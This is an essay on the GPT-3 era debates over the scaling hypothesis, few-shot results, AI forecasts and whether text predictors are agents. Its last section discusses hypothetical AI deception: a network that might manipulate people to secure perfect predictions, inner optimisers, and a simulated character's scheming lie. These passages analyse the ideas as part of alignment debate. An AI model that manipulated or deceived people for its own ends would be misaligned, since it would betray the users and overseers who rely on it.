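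The target is uncertain. It is near the low end of the 0.6 to 1.3 bits that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Shannon also used a different text from GPT-3's, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen guessed from other benchmarks that GPT-3's loss was still about twice a person's. Closing that gap would, by the formula, take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation and cost around $10 trillion in 2020. Branwen called this extrapolation irresponsible. It also relies on benchmarks that compared perplexities, and a model with twice a person's perplexity doesn't have twice the person's loss. If GPT-3's perplexity was twice a person's, the formula gives about 40,000 times the computation.

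One of these benchmarks put human perplexity at 12. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced this number to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers behind that study fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some early models, then extended it far beyond their data to estimate human perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the number and measured human prediction directly.

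In one experiment, 60 people read web pages one token at a time and guessed each token before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of pages, and a model with only 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. People's unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words.

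Language models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to guess the most likely one, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 players saw pairs of tokens, one from the real text and one from the smallest GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. A player's probability for the real token is 1 divided by the sum of every token's odds relative to it. Since the most likely tokens make up most of that sum, Shlegeris and colleagues could estimate it from a small sample. People did worse than the smallest GPT-2.

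This second result is less reliable because the players could choose from only eleven levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally poor at putting numbers on their confidence. The first experiment avoids these problems, and its result supports the same conclusion.

The smallest GPT-2 didn't think or write as well as a person. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing and predicting are different tasks, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probabilities to all the likely ones, including different spellings, formats and names. A model trained on millions of pages has learned more about these details than any person has. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) draws a similar lesson from the experiments: a model may predict better than people because it has stored more knowledge, and could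 still be poor at planning.

Matching the average human loss is therefore not evidence that a model thinks as well as a human, because the model can more than make up for its reasoning failures by predicting commas and place names better than people do.

But Branwen's question was about every text, and that version of the argument still holds. A model that predicted the next line of a new mathematical proof as well as a mathematician would have to do much of what the mathematician does, or something equally good. When Shlegeris and colleagues wrote their paper, some people still outperformed language models on a set of competition maths problems, even though small models had long been better than people at predicting web pages. Researchers have to look at the difficult passages separately to compare a model's thinking with a person's.

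The idea that lower loss brings more intelligence doesn't need a human benchmark either. Jakub Pachocki, who now has Sutskever's old job at OpenAI, defends it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data, and he wants AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. The post gives losses for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Loss fell 23% from GPT-3.5 to that model, close to the corrected figure for GPT-2 to GPT-3. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the losses have been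 falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025.

These models also had training that GPT-3 didn't, so the fall in loss may not account for all of their new abilities. Pachocki's post also notes that reasoning in written steps helps models solve hard problems but doesn't lower their loss, so loss evidently doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable.

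### Why Branwen had doubted it

Branwen had known the pretraining thesis for years and found it logically sound but unconvincing, "too much like a magic trick". Other methods also solve all of AI in theory. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, would need a computer bigger than the universe. A perfect predictor might be equally impractical, and what is true of perfect prediction need not be true at any loss a real model can reach.

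*The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways in which this could have happened:

- Reasoning might leave such faint traces in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it.
- Models might have to be unimaginably larger before they learned anything beyond surface patterns.
- The design might be incapable of abstraction, so that models stopped improving at a poor level.
- Training might work, but the model might spend all its capacity on absorbing more facts.

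GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that these fears had been misplaced. It counts against the first three, since it could do new things and its loss was still falling as predicted. The last fear is harder to dismiss. By the formula, another 1,000 times the computation would reduce the loss by about 0.16 bits per character, more than ten times the reduction from getting Janelle's pronoun right. A model could achieve that by learning many subtle skills, but it could also do so by learning more facts. Branwen's argument about arithmetic gives a reason to expect skills, because a general method eventually takes less space than a list of answers. The argument is strongest where the same method applies to a great many examples, and some kinds of reasoning may be too rare in text for that.

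### The strong and weak hypotheses

Researchers could agree that scale matters but disagree about what to scale. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a suitable design, such as the transformer, they need only train ever larger networks. Under this hypothesis, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

Branwen thought that OpenAI was betting on this, and that its rival DeepMind held a weaker version. In that version, general intelligence needs a number of different algorithms that together do what a mammal's brain does. Researchers have to invent and tune each one before they can scale it up. Memory, exploration and planning might each need its own algorithm. Language and logic would be fairly small additions, so a machine as intelligent as a rat would be most of the way to one as intelligent as a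 person. Branwen expected this approach to take another decade or two.

That was an outsider's interpretation of DeepMind, based largely on its research projects and its interest in neuroscience. It also offered an explanation for why DeepMind, which had more money than OpenAI, hadn't built GPT-3 first. Branwen thought DeepMind had everything it needed except the belief that the approach would work.

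When a model fails at something, researchers who accept the strong hypothesis should first try a bigger model, while those who accept the weak one should look for the missing part. Few-shot learning was evidence for the strong hypothesis, because nobody had designed a part for it and it improved with model size. But one such ability doesn't show that all the others will develop the same way.

### Developmental stages

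In July 2020 the LessWrong writer orthonormal made a similar case without relying on loss figures. *Developmental Stages of GPTs* starts from the fact that the GPT models have nearly the same design, which suggests that their differences come from size. It compares these differences to the stages of a child's development. As the models grew, they mastered grammar, then sensible content, then tone, and causal inference and planning might come next.

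Before GPT-3, orthonormal thought AI was one or two conceptual breakthroughs away from changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. After GPT-3, orthonormal thought it possible that no more breakthroughs were needed, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. OpenAI's numbering has since reached GPT-6, but current models also train on instructions and people's preferences, so reaching that number doesn't by itself test a claim about prediction.

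The comparison with children is suggestive but weaker than it seems. Psychologists know the usual order of children's developmental stages because they have observed many children. orthonormal had only one series of models, and could name each stage only after a model had reached it. The series didn't show whether planning was a stage of the same kind as grammar, or how much larger a model would have to be to reach it.

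Planning ability may depend on how a model is trained as well as on its size. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, models failed to learn a simple planning task, and the paper attributes this to next-token training rather than to the transformer design. A larger model trained the same way might fail too. But the paper also cites evidence that models can learn some multi-step problems by next-token prediction if the training text spells out each step, including problems they couldn't learn otherwise.

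## Did GPT-3's results bear out the scaling hypothesis?

Branwen thought GPT-3 had vindicated the scaling hypothesis. nostalgebraist, who had worked with GPT-2 just as closely, read the same paper with growing annoyance and wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* in late May 2020, within days of the release. The post started the most detailed argument of that year over what GPT-3 had shown. nostalgebraist was disappointed with the paper but thought highly of the model, and suspected that OpenAI had found a poor way of showing what it could do.

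### A bigger GPT-2

The first complaint was that GPT-3 showed little that was new. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had been an advance because people didn't yet know what very large transformers could do. Other groups had since built transformers with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was only about ten times the size of the largest of these, and nostalgebraist saw it as a larger demonstration of the same thing.

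The second complaint was about few-shot learning. Researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. With only the examples in its prompt, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned systems on a few tests and lost to them on most. It did only fairly well on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests created because transformers had made the previous set too easy. In the 2021 follow-up, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-3 roughly matched a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, on most tasks. The fine-tuned models had usually seen more examples, though sometimes only a few hundred.

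In one of the paper's graphs, the SuperGLUE score rose between no examples in the prompt and one, then stayed nearly flat as more were added. A model that was learning the task as it read should have kept improving. A second, more impressive graph showed larger models gaining more from extra examples. nostalgebraist, who had at first overlooked this graph, didn't think it was much evidence of how well the model understood language.

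The paper gave very little space to the experiment nostalgebraist liked best. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". This is close to the wug test, a kind of task earlier language programs had generally done badly on. Brown and colleagues tried six invented words and got six good sentences, but they didn't run a larger test or compare model sizes, as they had for some forty less interesting tasks.

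### Flat lines and sudden jumps

The longest exchange in the comments was with a LessWrong user called dxu, who thought the important question was whether few-shot learning would keep improving as models grew. nostalgebraist agreed, but thought the answer was mostly no. Loss had fallen smoothly up to 175 billion parameters, but scores on many tasks had levelled off well short of the fine-tuned systems, and scores on others fluctuated too much to show a trend. The exceptions included school science questions, some pronoun puzzles and much of the translation.

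Both of them were looking at the same graphs, in an appendix that covers every task and all eight model sizes.

| Task | What the model has to do | nostalgebraist's reading | dxu's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | Flat, with a gap that more scale probably won't close | A bigger model might still improve suddenly |
| ANLI | Decide whether a statement fits a description, using questions written to fool language models | Flat | On the third set of questions, noise up to 13 billion parameters, then a jump |
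| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | Too noisy to tell | Flat from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters, then a jump |
| Arithmetic | Add, subtract or multiply | A basic skill that appears only at very large scale, and unreliably | Mostly flat up to 6.7 billion parameters, then rapid improvement |

dxu's argument was that a flat line has two possible explanations. The design may be unable to do the task, or the model may still be too small, in which case the score could shoot up at some larger size, as water suddenly freezes at a certain temperature. Several scores had already stayed flat across many sizes and then risen. On this view the late arrival of arithmetic was good news for scaling, because a network with no particular aptitude for sums had learned to do them anyway.

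nostalgebraist first thought this was a fair point, then went back to the graphs and decided that the supposed jumps looked like noise from having too little data behind each plotted point. They left it there.

Noise is a good explanation for some of dxu's cases. One test, CB, has only 56 questions in the version that Brown and colleagues used for these graphs, so a single answer moves the score by almost two percentage points. Noise is a poor explanation for BoolQ, which has more than 3,000 questions and whose score rose by about seven points at the last step. It doesn't explain the arithmetic results at all, since the 13-billion-parameter model got about half of its two-digit additions right and GPT-3 got all of them.

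WiC was a weak example for the other side. GPT-3 scored 49% with Brown and colleagues' prompt, which is about chance, but a later commenter reported that someone had closed half the gap just by rewording the prompt. Still, a weakness of dxu's argument is that anyone can use it to explain any flat line by saying that the model is too small, with no way to work out how much bigger it would have to be.

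### What had GPT-3 learned about arithmetic?

Arithmetic mattered to both sides because it looked like reasoning. nostalgebraist was willing to assume that GPT-3 hadn't simply memorised the answers. In that case, nostalgebraist thought, it might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, or it might have a general ability to pick up any formal system from examples, including ordinary arithmetic.

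If GPT-3 had already learned ordinary arithmetic, the examples in the prompt could only indicate which task to do. Brown and colleagues had supplied fifty, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine, except perhaps to rule out a version of addition in which "52" means "37". A general ability to learn unfamiliar arithmetics from examples would be far more remarkable, and nostalgebraist doubted that a model trained on language would have it. Researchers could test for it by giving GPT-3 made-up arithmetics, in which the symbols have unfamiliar meanings, and seeing whether it did about as well.

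Some commenters were already convinced. One, dmtea, called GPT-3 "the first ever proto-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and compared it to a child who has just reached primary school. Another thought general reasoning was the simplest explanation, since it would account for the sums, the analogies and the invented words. nostalgebraist replied that the analogies and invented words involved English, so they couldn't show whether the model could reason without it.

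Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with fifty. Most of the gain came from the first example, which slightly supports the view that examples mainly identify the task. The later gain is harder to explain that way, though more examples may also have made the format clearer. GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised the answers, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data for these additions and found fewer than 1% of them.

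But GPT-3 got only about 9% of five-digit additions right. A person who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length, with occasional mistakes. GPT-3 had not reliably learned that method, and none of these results can show whether it had a patchy grasp of ordinary addition or a patchy general ability.

### Who had predicted what?

dxu also accused nostalgebraist of hindsight. Someone who finds a result unimpressive ought to be able to say what they had expected, so what would nostalgebraist have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters? The answer was better language modelling, similar gains on other tasks, and fine-tuning still well ahead. dxu thought this amounted to predicting that existing trends would continue for some unknown distance.

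nostalgebraist found it unsurprising that test scores improve as loss falls, but didn't expect few-shot learning to catch up with fine-tuning. The apparent contradiction is resolved by nostalgebraist's view of what the models already understood. nostalgebraist thought that even GPT-2 had much of the understanding these tests look for, that bigger models had it in a less noisy form, and that fine-tuning was a better way to bring it out than few-shot learning. In this argument, nostalgebraist felt like a dog owner who criticises a badly designed study of empathy in dogs, and then has to answer people who assume the owner thinks dogs have none.

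The demand for predictions was reasonable, but the enthusiasts couldn't have met it either. Branwen knew of nobody who had forecast GPT-3's abilities in numbers. The enthusiasts had predicted only the direction of change. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in the most upvoted comment that the GPT-2 paper had predicted more impressive and general abilities from the same design at larger scale, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. nostalgebraist accepted this description but disagreed about how exciting it was.

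A further comment, apparently also by Kokotajlo, said that GPT-3 had raised the writer's confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up. The writer's probability of being within five years of "some sort of transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, had risen from about 20% to 30%. The odds rose sixfold for the first claim and less than twofold for the second, so the writer treated GPT-3 as much stronger evidence that language models could be scaled up than that transformative AI was near.

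Branwen was less patient, and compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbial referee who is never satisfied. On 10 June Scott Alexander tried to make sense of the quarrel in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) released as an episode two days later. Alexander broadly trusted both writers on AI, and both had done a lot with GPT-2 (Branwen had even got it to play some chess), yet they had drawn opposite conclusions. Alexander admitted he didn't know enough to say who was right. nostalgebraist thought long experience with GPT-2 was itself a reason to be less impressed, having watched the model grow through four sizes without turning into anything new.

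### An AI overhang?

The dispute mattered in practice to people worried about AI because, if scale was enough, the next big jump depended mainly on when someone decided to pay for it.

Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, made this argument in late July 2020 in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* An overhang is a period in which people could already build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised that it's possible. When someone does, the result is much more capable than anyone expected. Jones thought GPT-3 might make people realise this. It cost an estimated $5 million in computing to train, which is a lot for a research project but almost nothing for a company the size of Google. At the same prices, a project a hundred times larger would cost about $500 million. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects of that size at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with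 timelines measured in months".

Normally, developers have to wait for cheaper chips before they can train larger models, which gives safety researchers some time. In an overhang, cheap enough chips already exist, so capability can rise as fast as companies are willing to spend.

One commenter asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, hadn't already built such a model. Perhaps it had and was keeping quiet, or perhaps engineers had to train a hundred billion parameters before they could learn to train a trillion. Another doubted that Google had much use for GPT-3, and said that someone there with the power to approve $15 million would have to believe in the market. A third compared Google to the big carmakers, which took a long time to switch to electric cars even though anyone in the previous fifteen years could have seen that electric cars were the future.

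The carmaker comparison matched later events best. Nine months later, nobody had announced a project using close to a hundred times GPT-3's computation, and Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" in retrospect. But Google and DeepMind moved heavily into scaling over the following two years. Jones had been right that money wasn't the obstacle, but had underestimated how long large organisations take to change their minds.

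### Forecasts made from GPT-3

Other writers estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, published in August 2020, the Google researcher Alex Irpan moved his date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2045 to 2035 and his date for a 50% chance from 2050 to 2045. He left his date for a 90% chance at 2070. Irpan said that the particular years came from gut feeling.

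Ajeya Cotra, one of the two researchers behind the 2026 calculation about falling loss, used a model to work out her estimates. She wrote a long report on AI timelines between May 2019 and July 2020, and GPT-3 came out just as she was finishing it. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that the report gave transformative AI a probability of about 15% by 2036, with a median date of about 2050.

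Her main method was to estimate how many parameters a network would need to match a person at some task, and then how much training a network of that size would require. The amount of training depends on what she called the task's horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. For predicting text, one token is enough, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task like learning a new skill, it might take days of experience to find out whether a strategy works, so training would take far more computation. A model could therefore match a person at predicting a word and still be a long way from being able to run a project.

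Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used this idea to interpret GPT-3's test scores. Finnveden sorted the tasks into eleven categories and put the scores on a common scale, where 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the maximum, so 75% on a yes-or-no test becomes 0.5. Finnveden then plotted the scores against loss. Plotting them against parameters would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which isn't the most efficient amount for each size. Finnveden used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate how much computation each further reduction in loss would take.

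Most categories improved at similar rates and in roughly straight lines. This looks different from nostalgebraist's list of flat and noisy tasks, partly because averaging many tasks smooths out the noise in each. The exceptions were ANLI, arithmetic, and unscrambling words. Scores on the last two stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. Finnveden took this as some evidence that other abilities might also arrive suddenly, but thought it more likely happened because these tasks are narrow, so a model that learns the trick can apply it to almost every question.

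Finnveden extended the trends both as straight lines and as S-shaped curves that flatten near the top, and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. With either extrapolation, another hundredfold increase in computation probably wouldn't be enough to master many of the tests. Text might also run short, since the largest public collection of web pages held a little over a trillion tokens. But Finnveden thought developers could find at least ten times more by drawing on emails, video and Google's 40 million scanned books, which might add about four trillion words.

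High scores would still be weak evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas, since none of the tests required either. Finnveden guessed that a model that mastered all the tests would remain much worse than people at many important things, but would be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling, summarising papers and writing routine code. Companies now sell language models for all four uses.

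### How the arguments have aged

Around the end of 2021, nostalgebraist reviewed the original post and said that it held up well. nostalgebraist still thought it was wrong to describe few-shot learning as a model learning how to learn, and still found "Our 175B model can do as well as BERT" an underwhelming result. But nostalgebraist took back the complaint about the name and the line calling the paper nearly the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. Nobody had known what such a large increase in size would do, nostalgebraist now argued, and it was worth finding out even if the answer was nothing very new.

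The most significant admission was that nostalgebraist had misjudged prompting. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot learning in practice and that OpenAI was only using it to show what the model knew, so it came as a complete surprise when OpenAI began letting people use GPT-3 through prompts that summer. In the original thread, nostalgebraist had expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning as a tool. Today nearly everyone who uses a language model does so by typing a request. The prediction still has some merit, because the training that current models get after pretraining is a kind of fine-tuning. Developers now do it once for all their users, whereas nostalgebraist had pictured each user doing it for a particular task.

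The 2021 follow-up also gave the clearest account of where the two camps parted. nostalgebraist broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data.
2. It may fall all the way to the floor set by the randomness of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models get smarter fast enough, as loss falls, for this to matter soon.

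nostalgebraist accepted the first three. The fourth rested on the belief that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and few-shot scores were bad evidence for that. A larger model is better at doing a task and also better at guessing which task the prompt is asking for, and the score mixes the two together. The useful abilities might all lie in the last sliver of loss above the floor, out of anyone's reach.

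From this, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work. They would also get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would remain weak compared with their other abilities and have little effect. By the time the draft came out that November, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed everything in it.

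The second half of this forecast was wrong, though the first half was good. Language models have since produced groundbreaking mathematics, which takes abstract reasoning that is far from banal. One commenter on the 2020 post did better, predicting that a model ten to a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would almost certainly be able to use calculus and trigonometry in a human-like way after seeing a few examples. But the models that do mathematics well today have had a lot of training besides next-token prediction, so their success isn't a clean test of either forecast.

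In May 2022, Branwen judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the hypothesis had held up. Branwen recalled that the consensus in 2020 was that the GPT-3 paper was a disappointment. That may have been true of researchers in general, but on LessWrong the most popular reply disagreed with nostalgebraist, whose post drew so many downvotes that another user objected.

### Was GPT-3 a jump?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different argument about GPT-3 in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily on its way to transforming the world, and Yudkowsky expected abrupt leaps. If GPT-3 had been a leap, it would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano denied that it had surprised people like him, and said it was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He added that nobody could really establish who had been surprised unless they both made predictions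 in advance, and he had joined the discussion largely to get Yudkowsky to make some.

Whether GPT-3 bore out the scaling hypothesis depends on the measure. Its loss fell almost exactly on the trend set by earlier models, but accuracy on two-digit addition jumped from half to 100% with one step up in model size. One participant in the wider discussion thought loss was the wrong measure, since GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with how well it predicted a standard collection of old text. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both find support in GPT-3, because a smooth trend in loss had produced sudden changes in accuracy.

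### What scale did and what other methods added

Since 2020, developers have made models larger and also changed how they train and use them, so working out how much of the progress came from scale takes some care.

In programming, language models did much better than their computing budgets alone would predict. *Scaling AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at how often programs written by a language model pass their tests, and its figures show diminishing returns to spending. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million took the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%, but a billion-dollar model would apparently reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one about 90%. The record was already higher than any of these figures because people had found more inventive ways of using the models they had.

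By 2025, reinforcement learning seemed to be improving models more than larger pretraining was. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from further pretraining compared with reinforcement learning. This was an inference from outside the company, but if it was right, most of what was new in GPT-5 came from reinforcement learning, which the GPT-3 paper hadn't tried.

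That made it look as though the approach of 2020 was running out, but in early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models began falling seven times as fast. Growth in computation is an unlikely explanation, because by the formula for GPT-3, the number of tenfold increases in computation each year would also have had to rise roughly sevenfold. Better pretraining methods are a more likely cause. Branwen's claim that lower loss brings more intelligence has held up well, but much of the recent fall in loss has probably come from new training methods, whereas the strong scaling hypothesis predicted that most of it would come from larger networks.

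## Does a text predictor count as an agent?

Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 were agents mattered in practice because a system that pursues a badly chosen goal might deceive people or resist shutdown, while one that only continues text might do neither. Part of the argument, though, was only about what "agent" means.

Suppose the prompt is a scene from a play. Harker, a bookkeeper, has been stealing from the shop where he works and has to get the owner, Ruth, out of the building before an auditor arrives. Ruth asks him where the ledger is, and the prompt ends with Harker's name and a colon. A good model might continue with Harker telling her that he left the ledger at the bookbinder's, which closes in twenty minutes, so she had better hurry.

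The scheming in this line could belong to any of these:

- the training process, which adjusted the model's weights
- the trained network, which turns the prompt into probabilities for the next token
- Harker, the character whose words the network produces

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) takes agency to mean roughly having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to get what one prefers. Within the story, Harker fits this description. He wants Ruth to leave, works out that mentioning a closing time will make her hurry, and mentions one. The training process lowers the loss, but it doesn't fit the description, since the loss doesn't depend on whether Ruth leaves.

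It is harder to say whether the trained network is an agent, because it produces Harker's lie but would just as readily produce Ruth's next line, in which she asks why he is sweating.

### The 2019 argument about loss

Gurkenglas, the LessWrong user who wrote *Implications of GPT-2*, thought text predictors might become superintelligent without being utility maximisers. A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action it expects to lead to the most valuable outcome, and many of the field's worst scenarios involved one. A commenter asked whether GPT-2 wasn't a maximiser too, since training makes its loss as small as possible.

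A defender of the post answered that training a network is different from maximising utility. A utility maximiser chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Training adjusts weights to improve a score, which involves no model of the world and no actions such as manipulating a person. The defender conceded the other side's point that the finished weights might contain an implicit model of the world. In the example, predicting Harker's line well takes some knowledge of shops, auditors and what Ruth is likely to believe, which the network may have even though the training process does not.

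The objector then described how a very capable network might become dangerous even though its only goal is to do well on its current prediction. Such a network might prefer to be in a "good invocation", an occasion on which its prediction turns out to be perfect. Suppose it is about to predict Harker's next word and expects a penalty of 1.5, but its output could lead someone to run the same prompt 99 more times, with a perfect score guaranteed each time. If the network can't tell which of the 100 occasions it is in, its expected penalty is only 0.015. It would then have a reason to influence people, without caring about the future as such.

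The defender called this imagining "ghosts in the machine". Training rewards only the accuracy of the immediate prediction, and a prediction has no effect on which text the network sees next. A network that reasoned about good invocations would therefore gain nothing during training, and might predict worse. The defender also pointed out that the loss is undefined after training, since generated text has no true next word to check a prediction against. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for the network to minimise its loss at that stage.

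The objector had no direct answer. After more thought, they suggested that the danger might be better described as an inner optimiser, a goal-seeking process inside the network. Without one, they wrote, a trained predictor in effect tries only to do well on the kind of text it was trained on. This was a significant retreat from a claim about text prediction itself to one about what training might create.

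The point about undefined loss is weaker than it looks, because a chess program that learned by playing against itself also gets no reward after training, yet it still plays to win. The better argument is based on what training favoured. The chess program's moves led to wins and losses, so training favoured networks that steer toward wins. GPT-2's guesses never changed the text that followed, so training gave no advantage to a network that steered toward anything. The network is therefore unlikely to have low loss as a goal. This argument has little bearing on Harker, whose goal comes from the text.

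### Copying someone who has a goal

Alignment researchers were discussing imitation before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Some hoped that a system trained to copy people could act in the world without being directed at a goal. Early in 2019, a sceptic on LessWrong objected that copying without goals works only in familiar situations. To predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation, the imitator seemingly has to do the same kind of calculation as the person.

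Harker's scene is a fair test of this because it probably doesn't appear in the training text. A model could write a vague excuse from stock phrases. But it can only find a single line that both explains the missing ledger and gets Ruth out of the shop if something in the model connects the line to its effect on her.

Defenders of imitation replied that an imitator borrows its goals from the person it copies. If that person switches goals and the imitator follows, the imitator was never really directed at the first goal. This argument works best for a system that keeps learning from the person. GPT-2's and GPT-3's weights stopped changing when training ended, so they could follow a change of mind only if the text showed it or if they had learned how people change their minds.

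More capability also has a different effect when a model borrows its goal from a character. A cleverer Harker would be better at getting rid of Ruth, but a better model of the same Harker would only be better at portraying him. If the script makes him a clumsy liar, the better model should write a clumsier lie.

Gwern Branwen later went further, writing in an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* that "A sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent." The appendix discusses SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, and replies to an essay from September of that year, so it wasn't a first reaction to GPT-3.

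Branwen's main example is SayCan, a robot system. When someone asks the robot for a can of Coke, a language model helps it plan how to find the can, pick it up and bring it back, and it often succeeds. Branwen argues that if this isn't an agent, people need another word for such systems to discuss the dangers of "non-agents". Branwen also doesn't find it reassuring that a language model has no body. Almost as soon as OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in July 2020, people were showing it controlling web browsers.

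Branwen's slogan is true of some simulations and not others. Simulating a sum produces a real sum, but a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Harker's lie is closer to the sum, because the message about the bookbinder might get a real shop owner out of a real shop if someone connected the model to an email account. The scheme on the page lacks only a way to reach someone, and people have been quick to give models that ability.

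The appendix also considers whether developers could avoid the problem by removing human writing from the training data. Branwen doubts it, because treating things as agents is a useful shortcut even for things that plainly aren't. A person can predict a river's route by asking how it would "choose" to get downhill, without calculating the motion of the water. A network trained to predict only Pluto's orbit would have no use for this shortcut, but one trained on thousands of different systems might learn a general method of identifying a system and what it minimises, then reasoning as if the system were trying to minimise it.

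This part of the argument is much more speculative, and Branwen admits that nobody can say how many systems it would take. It also has a gap, because knowing how to reason like an agent doesn't by itself give a model a goal. A route planner finds the shortest way to the station without wanting to go there, and a network could reason about what a river "wants" in the same detached way. Such knowledge does make it easier for someone to turn the model into an agent.

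### A chameleon or an engine

The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed a middle position in July 2020 in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays by nine contributors, edited by Annette Zimmermann. Chalmers was inclined to credit GPT-3 with a weak form of intelligence and was open to its being conscious, but he thought it didn't look much like an agent. It seemed to have no goals or preferences "beyond completing text". He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them, and suggested that people should perhaps assess those agents instead.

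Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, described the same feature in another of the essays. If the prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 calls itself Sarah and speaks well of science, but if the prompt introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 calls itself Bob and criticizes it. Askell attributed this to the training data, which came from many agents, and concluded that GPT-3 had no coherent identity or set of beliefs across contexts.

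On this view, Harker and Ruth may each be agents, while the network that produces them is something else. Chalmers's qualification that GPT-3 had no goals beyond completing text left open whether completing text was itself a goal.

### Simulators and what they simulate

Conjecture's *Simulators*, published on 2 September 2022, developed the chameleon comparison into a theory. Its author, Janus, is a pseudonymous researcher who had used GPT-3 heavily. Janus quotes Chalmers and credits Gurkenglas as the first person Janus knew of to discuss what would happen if text prediction really worked.

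The theory separates a simulator from its simulacra, the things it simulates. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a rock and a person but don't share the person's goals. Similarly, one network produces Harker, Ruth and the furniture. Characters can appear together and work against each other, and they vanish when the scene ends. The network does nothing to keep Harker going or help him succeed, and it may well write his capture, because stories often end that way for villains.

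The way training scores predictions supports this. Suppose that in scenes like Harker's, the thief lies 60% of the time and confesses 40% of the time. A network that predicts these probabilities receives an average penalty of about 0.67 on that choice. If it instead gives lying a probability of 99%, because lying is better for Harker, the average penalty rises to about 1.85. Training therefore pushes the network toward the 60–40 split, and when a user samples from it, Harker confesses four times in ten, even though someone trying to help him would have him lie every time.

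Janus drew a general principle from this, the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model that aims at prediction can simulate agents pursuing any goals, well or badly, up to the limit of its own power. The name refers to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. With GPT-3, the network being trained was distinct from the characters that acted, and a falling loss didn't have to make either better at achieving goals. Alignment writers had usually assumed that the thing being trained and the agent were the same, as they tend to be when training works by reward.

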